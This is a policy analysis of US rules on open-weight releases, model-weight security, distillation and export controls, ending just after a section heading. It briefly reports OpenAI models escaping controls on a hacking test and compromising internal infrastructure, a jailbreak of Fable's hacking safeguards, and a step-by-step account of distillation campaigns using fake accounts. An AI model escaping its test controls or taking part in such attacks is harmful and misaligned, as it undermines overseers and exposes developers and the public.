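No federal rule currently prohibits American developers from publishing the weights of a general-purpose model or requires them to get permission first. Export regulations, the most obvious candidate for such a rule, generally exempt published material.

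Executive Order 14110 asked the Commerce Department to study whether to restrict the release of model weights, and NTIA published its report in July 2024. NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions and instead recommended that the government monitor open models in three steps. It did not rule out restrictions on future models.

1. Collect evidence. For each risk, officials would choose early warning signs, such as the abilities of the best closed models, and set a threshold and possible responses in advance.
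2. Evaluate it. They would compare the evidence with the thresholds and keep track of the policymaking runway.
3. Act on it. If marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits, the government could allow only hosted access to a class of models, require a licence before release, or tell hosting platforms not to carry the weights. It could also leave the weights alone and restrict the physical materials that an attacker would need.

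NTIA noted that a restriction works best if it is imposed before any open model has the ability in question, because nobody can reliably remove the ability afterwards. It also acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks from open models.

Some of CAISI's work since then fits the plan. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, measured uptake as well as ability, and found that people downloaded the model less than 5% as often as gpt-oss in the first month. CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. That was early enough to inform users, but CAISI had no power to delay the release.

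The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more favorable to open models. Its reasons are that startups can use them without depending on one provider, and that businesses and agencies can use them with data too sensitive to send to a vendor. The administration also hopes American open models will become global standards. The plan leaves the decision to publish with the developer and calls for agencies to create a supportive environment, for example by improving researchers' access to computing power. NTIA also leaves developers free to publish in practice, but it wanted thresholds at which the government would reconsider, which the Action Plan's passage on open models does not include.

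The White House has since applied the same approach to testing. Its voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 reportedly exempts American open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*; Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Citing American media, China's state news agency Xinhua adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that exempt models might face review later if their abilities advance sharply.

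This exemption looks backwards, since early testing is most valuable for a model that nobody can withdraw. It has some justification while American open models lag behind closed ones. If they are six months behind, the government has probably already tested a closed model with similar hacking abilities, and defenders have had time to patch. That justification no longer holds as soon as an American company publishes the weights of a model near the frontier, and a later review cannot recall them.

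The Senate draft that Stan described would let the government block unsafe models, a power it currently lacks for open releases. Meanwhile, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. However, open models have not become a formal security priority. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House left them off its list of 15 critical technologies in August.

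### Free speech and published weights

A law against publishing weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the federal government required a licence to export encryption software, and treated posting it on the internet as an export. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999) that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint on speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In Junger v. Daley (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

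The government can regulate code even if the First Amendment protects it as speech. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against publishing a program that decrypted DVDs. The judges accepted that code is speech, but found that the order applied to what the program did rather than what it expressed.

Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is. They consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or an explanation, which makes them look more like a machine than a text. But researchers share weights to test and criticise one another's work. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections regardless.

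Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, suggests what those protections might be. The Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge, and it put the burden on the censor to justify a ban. A statute that let an agency hold back weights above a defined level of danger, for a fixed period and with a fast appeal, would therefore have a better chance in court than a general ban on open release.

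### Chinese models beyond US reach

Even a lawful ban on American releases would leave the strongest open models available, because Chinese companies publish them. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December, nearly four weeks after Moonshot published those of K3.1 Pro. Blocking Ergo's release would have denied attackers little, because they could already download K3.1 Pro.

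An American restriction would matter more if a company wanted to publish a model stronger than any Chinese open one. The benefit would then last until a Chinese developer caught up. Three leading Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, were 130, 95 and 64 days behind the closed frontier when their weights were released, so the delay might be two to four months, or somewhat longer for hacking capabilities. The delay could be worthwhile if software companies used it to patch their products, but it would help much less against a biological threat.

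The government could instead try to keep Chinese models out of the United States. The administration was reportedly considering a ban in July 2026, after the launch of K3. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) pointed out that a ban could be almost impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded. By September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

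The administration has also been reluctant to act against the developers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June the administration held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, although an interagency panel had approved the listing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no such listing of open-weight developers as of mid-October and describes government purchasing bans as one of Washington's preferred measures. Such bans can keep Chinese models out of federal agencies but do not affect criminals who download them.

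The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. It blames low prices and the lack of a competitive American alternative, and its first group of recommendations is about building one. An American alternative would reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would reduce misuse only if its safeguards survived retraining, and experiments so far suggest that safeguards against use in hacking are unlikely to.

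## Protecting model weights from theft and copying

A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose them to hackers, employees or business partners. Customers can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Federal law punishes many of these acts but rarely requires the developer to prevent them.

### How weights get out

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a report on securing model weights and listed 38 ways to steal them. Most are ordinary methods that attackers have already used against other targets. A breach at LastPass, a password manager company, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee's copy still had it. Some methods need physical access but little money. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote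 control of a device.

Insiders may not need to break in. A foreign government can bribe or threaten an employee, or get its own candidate hired. In the best-known insider case in AI, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files to a personal account while he was involved with Chinese technology companies. The files covered chip and data-centre technology, not model weights. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026.

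The best-known leaks of model weights came through outsiders to whom the developer had given access. Meta's LLaMA model appeared online in March 2023, soon after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed a leak, which its chief executive blamed on an employee of an early customer.

A partner was also the weak point in April 2026, when outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group on a private Discord channel got in on launch day by guessing the model's web address. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg. The group based its guess on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers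 had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when the story broke later that month.

Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of impact on its core systems. The reports describe people using the model without copying its weights. Anthropic could therefore cut off their access, which it could not have done if they had taken the weights.

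RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and know-how that make models better. A company can lock up weights as a single file, but an employee can pass on these insights in a short conversation. A thief would still need chips and data to build a model from the insights, whereas someone who stole the weights could use the model almost immediately.

### RAND's five security levels

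RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
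| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, occasional integrity tests for staff, four independent layers |
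| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, software and hardware only from extremely reliable sources, eight independent layers |

RAND's security levels SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much a state wants the model. SL4 is meant to protect against the kind of operation that an attacker can run more than 100 times a year. SL5 is for the handful of targets that a leading state prioritizes.

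Limits on outgoing data work because weights are large. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the hardware lets out no more than one megabyte per second, a thief would need

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds,

or about twelve days of continuous copying, which gives the security team time to notice. RAND's experts argued about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it ineffective and certain to harm legitimate use.

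The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Their opinions were close on SL1 and SL2 but diverged completely at the top of the scale. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work, and RAND warns against treating its lists as a compliance standard.

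### Where the leading laboratories stand

No leading laboratory appears to publish its security level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, said the same before giving her own estimate. She also said some laboratories still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. By RAND's list, that practice alone would put a laboratory below SL2.

Two incidents in 2026 offer some further evidence. Under SL3, suppliers should be as secure as the developer itself, and the Mythos break-in suggests that at least one of Anthropic's contractors was not. In July, OpenAI's own models got past the controls on a hacking test. They compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's account, which is linked in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026). Neither incident shows that an intruder could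 have reached the weights, but both would be surprising at a company that had achieved SL4.

SL5 is almost certainly still out of reach. RAND judged it impossible in 2024 and expected that companies would need help from the national security agencies to achieve it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out draft requirements for AI data centres only in 2026, and an essay published by IFP, a think tank, proposes a national "sprint" to meet them. Until a laboratory lets an outside auditor confirm a higher level, it is safest to assume that the leading companies are around SL2 or SL3. The public scores for weight security, which were the lowest for any White House commitment, do not support a higher estimate.

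### Placing a developer on the scale

Suppose a company of 400 people hosts a model that is very good at hacking. It encrypts the weights, keeps them on central servers, tracks every copy and pays outsiders to test its defences. It has also installed hardware that limits outgoing data, which is an SL4 measure. But 150 researchers can open the raw weights, nobody looks for insider threats, and a contractor with weaker security helps run the servers.

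This company is at SL2. The expensive hardware does not raise its level, because RAND's levels are cumulative and strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. Three kinds of attacker remain:

- A disgruntled researcher could copy the weights slowly, or remove a drive.
- A criminal group could enter through the contractor or steal a researcher's credentials.
- A foreign intelligence agency could do either of these things, or recruit one of the 150 researchers.

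To reach SL3, the company would make researchers use software that blocks them from exporting the weights, and require a second person to approve sensitive actions. It would also start an insider-threat programme, hold the contractor to the company's own security standard and add a second independent layer of security. The researcher and the criminals would then probably fail. The intelligence agency might still succeed, and the company would have to spend far more to stop it.

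SL3 also limits the number of queries from each set of credentials to make it harder to copy a model by querying it. Someone can get around this limit by opening more accounts.

### How distillation works

Distillation lets a company copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining the weights. A company usually distills another company's hosted model as follows.

1. The copier chooses an ability, such as writing software, and produces thousands of prompts that call for it.
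2. It gets access to the model. If the provider does not serve its country, it can buy access from a reseller that runs networks of false accounts.
3. It sends the prompts and saves the answers. It may also ask the model to write out its reasoning, which is valuable training material.
4. It discards poor answers, for instance by running the code and keeping only what works.
5. It trains its own model to reproduce the remaining answers, one token at a time.

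In the last step, the training procedure tries to minimise a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the original model's answer, and p is the probability that the new model gives to yₜ given everything before it. If that probability is 10%, the token adds about 2.3 to the loss, compared with about 0.1 if it is 90%. Training changes the new model's weights until it gives the original's answers a high probability, and some of the ability carries over to prompts that were not in its training data.

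Someone copying a model can also have the original grade their own model's attempts at a task, then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

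| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | Basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe answers on political topics | Account data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Account data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Account data, technical infrastructure and the company's public product plans |

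A single request could look harmless, such as one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations on the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In DeepSeek's case, accounts also shared payment methods and synchronised their requests.

The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which helps explain why a limit on each account would not have stopped the campaigns. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

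Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The company responded by using automated detection, tightening checks on the educational and research accounts that copiers had exploited most, and sharing technical evidence with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. In October it reported further large campaigns and restricted users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that can help to extract the model's reasoning, according to Zhou.

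These defences apply only to traffic the provider can see. A laboratory can instead buy conversations that other people have had with a model, as Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

### How much distillation explains

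Anthropic's figures measure how much the laboratories allegedly took, not how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic claims that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on extraction from American models. The company competes with these laboratories and supports the export controls that such a finding would justify, and its post describes the evidence but does not include it. China's embassy in Washington rejected the wider American accusations as "unjustified suppression", according to SC Media.

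The volumes are small compared with a full training run. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, all 16 million would total about 32 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. DeepSeek's alleged share was less than 1% of the exchanges. The material is probably more valuable than its volume suggests, because developers use such data late in training, when a relatively small number of good examples can teach a model to reason or use tools.

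In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that foreign distillers could release much cheaper products that seem to match American models on certain benchmarks, ASIS International reports. His wording was more careful than some later accounts of the results of distillation, since a model can match another on a benchmark without matching it at harder or less familiar work.

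The House committee went further in November, concluding that much of China's apparent progress depends on extracted capabilities. It cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and false accounts. These findings are good supporting evidence that the copying takes place, but they do not establish how far behind the Chinese laboratories would be without it. Comparing similar models trained with and without the copied data would provide much better evidence of that.

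Whether distillation is theft is also disputed. Developers routinely distill their own models, and Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. In July the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Johnson (2026) accepted that such copying can harm national security but noted that it is hard to say who owns the data in AI systems. American developers trained their models partly on other people's writing, often without asking, which makes their complaint less sympathetic but does not justify the use of false accounts.

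### Laws that punish the taker

Three federal criminal laws are most relevant to someone who steals weights.

- Trade secret theft (18 U.S.C. 1832) covers stealing a secret for the economic benefit of anyone but its owner. An individual faces up to ten years in prison.
- Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) covers stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government or its agents, with a maximum of fifteen years.
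- Computer crime (18 U.S.C. 1030) covers breaking into a computer to obtain information, among other things.

The owner of a trade secret can also sue under 18 U.S.C. 1836.

None of these laws requires a developer to secure its weights. Trade secret law gives developers a reason to, because information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A company that left its weights on unprotected laptops could therefore lose a trade secret case against someone who stole them. The standard depends on the circumstances, and a court could easily accept security too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service.

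The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has a gap for insiders. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to open information do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for an improper purpose. A researcher who is allowed to open the weight files and copies them for a rival may therefore fall outside the Act, though trade secret law would still apply.

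Distillation fits these statutes less well. Under the trade secret statute, reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a secret, and a provider sells its model's answers to any customer who pays. But misrepresentation is improper under the same statute, and a laboratory that uses thousands of false accounts has misrepresented itself. Anthropic's post accuses the laboratories of violating its terms of service and regional restrictions, which is a complaint about breach of contract. An American judgment would be difficult to enforce against a company in China.

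### Security duties in defence contracts

No general federal statute requires private developers to secure their weights. The closest equivalent is in defence procurement, where the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, has included two relevant sections since December 2025.

Section 1512 concerns the Defense Department's own use of AI. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), it gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write a security policy for its AI systems, and until 31 August to report on threats and protective measures. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access among the risks the policy must address.

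Section 1513 is more important for developers. It requires the department to write a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it buys.

1. Whom and what does it reach? Contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. A summary on LexBlog says the covered components include source code and model weights.
2. What does it require? The strictest protection would apply to highly capable systems that are likely to attract attackers. The department must weigh the costs against the benefits, as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) notes, so a small supplier of ordinary software should face lighter rules.
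3. Who checks? The department must add the framework to its procurement regulations and to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its existing scheme for checking contractors' security. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that this would make the framework binding on contractors once the department has developed it.
4. What follows a breach? The company could lose the contract. If it had falsely claimed to comply, it could also be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. Freshfields notes that the Justice Department reached a steady run of settlements over contractors' cybersecurity in 2025.

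The timing of CMMC's second phase, which would expand certification by outside assessors, has become uncertain. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reported that the Pentagon suspended the phase on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to begin.

Even a finished framework would leave large gaps, because it covers only AI that the department acquires. It would not cover a stronger model that a company keeps for its own research, or a developer with no defence business. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after a dispute over how the military could use its model, so the framework might not apply to the company, even though its hacking model caused the most alarm in Washington.

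Congress has considered going further. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, lists the theft of weights as a "covered incident" for companies that supply frontier models to the department. The definition also includes attempted theft, serious vulnerabilities and a model's attempts to copy its own weights elsewhere. An amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) the same month would add strategies for protecting advanced AI weights to a list of the department's tasks.

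The defence act for fiscal year 2027 is not yet law. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Its section 234 would create a pilot programme for tools that automatically monitor data security in AI systems. The pilot may help the defence department choose better software, but it would not require developers to protect their weights.

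### Federal action on distillation

In an April memo, Kratsios promised that the administration would work with AI companies to identify copying campaigns, develop safeguards and consider sanctions. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, which the House committee used in its investigation. But by mid-October the executive branch had produced no comprehensive policy on distillation, according to Zhou.

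The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that the bill would have the Commerce Secretary identify, publicise and punish foreign entities that carry out "model extraction attacks". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0. It had not passed by mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to enact it.

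IAPS also suggests using existing powers, including the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which authorises sanctions on foreigners who commit significant trade secret theft. Using the Act would raise the question of whether distillation counts as such theft. H.R. 8283 has an advantage because it addresses model extraction by name.

A more modest bipartisan bill, reported in October, would have NIST develop guidance against distillation and bring companies together on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The House committee's November recommendations include sharing threat information and penalizing those who extract capabilities illicitly. Penalties may deter a company that wants to sell abroad or buy American technology, but they will do less to deter one that already expects to be cut off, so detection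 by providers will remain important.

### Whether to make security mandatory

The main argument for a mandatory standard is that a developer bears only part of the loss when someone steals its model. Suppose a set of controls costs $40 million a year and lowers the annual chance of theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $500 million in lost business, the controls save it an average of $25 million a year, which is less than they cost, so it has no commercial reason to buy them. If the same theft would also do $2 billion of damage to other people, for example through attacks on hospitals and banks, the total saving is $125 million a year, about three times the cost of the controls. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence, but some of the loss from a theft would fall on people other than the developer.

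Concern about this gap is growing in Washington. Senator Jim Banks asked officials in June to consider how the government could protect model weights from China and other adversaries, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026).

Each security restriction also slows down researchers, who work with weights every day. RAND found that SL4 requires sacrificing much more productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and that some SL5 measures could take years to put in place. Experts disagreed most about the most burdensome measures, which weakens the case for writing them into law. A detailed standard can also lead a company to satisfy the checklist while neglecting a weakness specific to its own systems.

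The burden on smaller firms depends mostly on which models the rule covers. A startup that adapts a public model has no secret weights worth protecting at SL3. A small company that trains a dangerous model is a harder case, because the damage from a theft depends on the model, not the company's size. It could store its weights with a cloud provider that already meets the standard, but it would still have to control its own staff's access.

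Another objection is that security only delays others from getting a model's capabilities. The House committee reports that in September an American developer judged the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, to be comparable at building complete software exploits to Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. Someone who had stolen Mythos Preview's weights in April would therefore have had a lead of about five months over everyone else. That could be enough time for the thief to carry out a serious series of attacks or, if the theft failed, for defenders to repair a great deal of software. The case for spending heavily on security is strongest for models that are well ahead of anything people can download.

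SL3 is the most defensible level to require for such models. It addresses insiders and criminal groups, most of its measures already exist, and experts disagreed far less about its details than about those of SL4 and SL5. Requiring SL5 now would hold companies to a standard that RAND considers impossible to meet without government help.

A security mandate would also need a rule about publishing weights. RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model that is already public, so a sensible standard would exempt published weights. But if developers could still publish freely, a company could avoid the cost of protecting a dangerous model by publishing its weights.

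## Using export controls on models and on access to them

Export law is one of the few binding tools the federal government already has to restrict who gets an American model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to stop foreigners from using two models whose weights had stayed on their developer's servers. The department could not have restricted a model with published weights in this way, because the export regulations exempt published software.

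### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President broad authority over exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. Unlike earlier export statutes, it does not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

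1. The item. The regulations reach everything in the United States and all US-origin items anywhere in the world, but not published software, as BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out. The most sensitive items have their own entries on a control list. Each entry has a code, such as 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Anything within the regulations but not on the list is "EAR99" and usually needs no licence.
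2. The destination. A listed item may need a licence for China but not for France.
3. The user and the use. Even an EAR99 item needs a licence if the exporter knows that it is going to, for example, Chinese military intelligence.
4. The licence. If any of these facts triggers a requirement, the exporter must apply to BIS before the transaction. The State, Defense and Energy Departments also review applications.

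A company that skips this process risks civil penalties. Wilful violations are crimes, with up to 20 years in prison for an individual.

If a company in Seattle shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country, called a deemed export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* applies this rule to technology and source code, but not to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A person's country is their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The rule does not cover US citizens, US permanent residents, or "protected individuals" such as refugees, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

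BIS normally sets licence requirements in rules that apply to everyone, but it can also send one company a private "is informed" letter saying that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it published a broader rule.

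### The classification for model weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, put model weights on the control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It created classification 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would have needed authorisation to send those weights abroad. Open weights were exempt, in line with the general exemption for published software, so the rule would not have controlled the same model if its developer had posted the weights online.

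Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, Commerce announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule and planned to repeal it, so the control on weights never took practical effect.

The rule then remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months, though later commentary often describes it as already rescinded. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined what Commerce had done. The dispute was about the Congressional Review Act, which requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses of Congress before the rule takes effect.

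Commerce argued that its press release only began a process. GAO agreed about the repeal, because Commerce had not yet taken the steps needed to complete it. But GAO concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress, because the decision was definitive, applied to every company and suspended the licensing duties in practice. The ruling, dated 12 May 2026, did not restore enforcement.

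Exporters were also confused about which older rules still applied, because the repeal had been announced but not completed. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that a 2023 chip licensing requirement still covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

On 19 November 2026, BIS removed 4E091, the only entry specifically for model weights, in a rule mainly about chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the agency deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept some of its chip provisions. Unless another entry covers a model, its weights are presumably EAR99, and a developer could send them to most customers abroad without a licence.

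### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

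The two sides give very different accounts of what happened next. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the technique could make a cyber weapon operable, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

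Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June. He told the company it would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. He did not give the evidence behind this concern.

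The order, as Anthropic described it, still allowed Americans to use both models. But the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, after Anthropic had addressed the risks that led to the shutdown, according to a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed a licence any longer, including for deemed exports, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 returned the next day.

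Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Those commitments are therefore firmer than ordinary voluntary ones, although no statute or published rule contains them.

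Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter blocks harmless programming requests more often too.

The public evidence for the order is thin. Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced it. If that result is correct, the order kept nothing in the Amazon report from a foreign intelligence service, though Anthropic had an interest in that result. A technique that revealed little in one report might have revealed more to a skilled attacker, but the government has published nothing to show this.

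The choice of company raised suspicion too. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was still going on, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done it, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both its old and new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong.

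### The legal authorities in the letter

Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence and a statute on emerging technologies. Neither clearly supports an order this broad.

BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* allows the agency to require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries. It covers any item subject to the regulations, so Commerce could act without finding Fable on the control list or using 4E091, which was still formally in force in June. 4E091 would have been little help anyway, since it covered model weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive.

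The order covered every foreign national, although § 744.22 concerns only a short list of countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of provision odd for this reason. Commerce's best answer is probably that the regulation expressly covers diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer could use an account in France, and Anthropic had just admitted that it couldn't check nationalities. This concern is reasonable, but the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service that a hostile government might want.

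Anthropic was also unlikely to get a licence, because BIS reviews applications under § 744.22 with a presumption of denial. The company's realistic choices were therefore to negotiate or go to court.

The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817 (text on FindLaw), is a closer match for new technology. It allows interim controls, which Commerce can impose by telling a company that it now needs a licence. However, these controls apply to technologies that the government has already identified through a process involving several agencies and a public comment period. Commerce appears able to impose a control quickly, but not to skip the identification.

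In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it. Kessler later said that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because "is informed" letters follow a different procedure from licences. His answer may be enough for § 744.22, which does not mention such a process, but it does not address the objection under § 4817.

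### Whether a reply is a release

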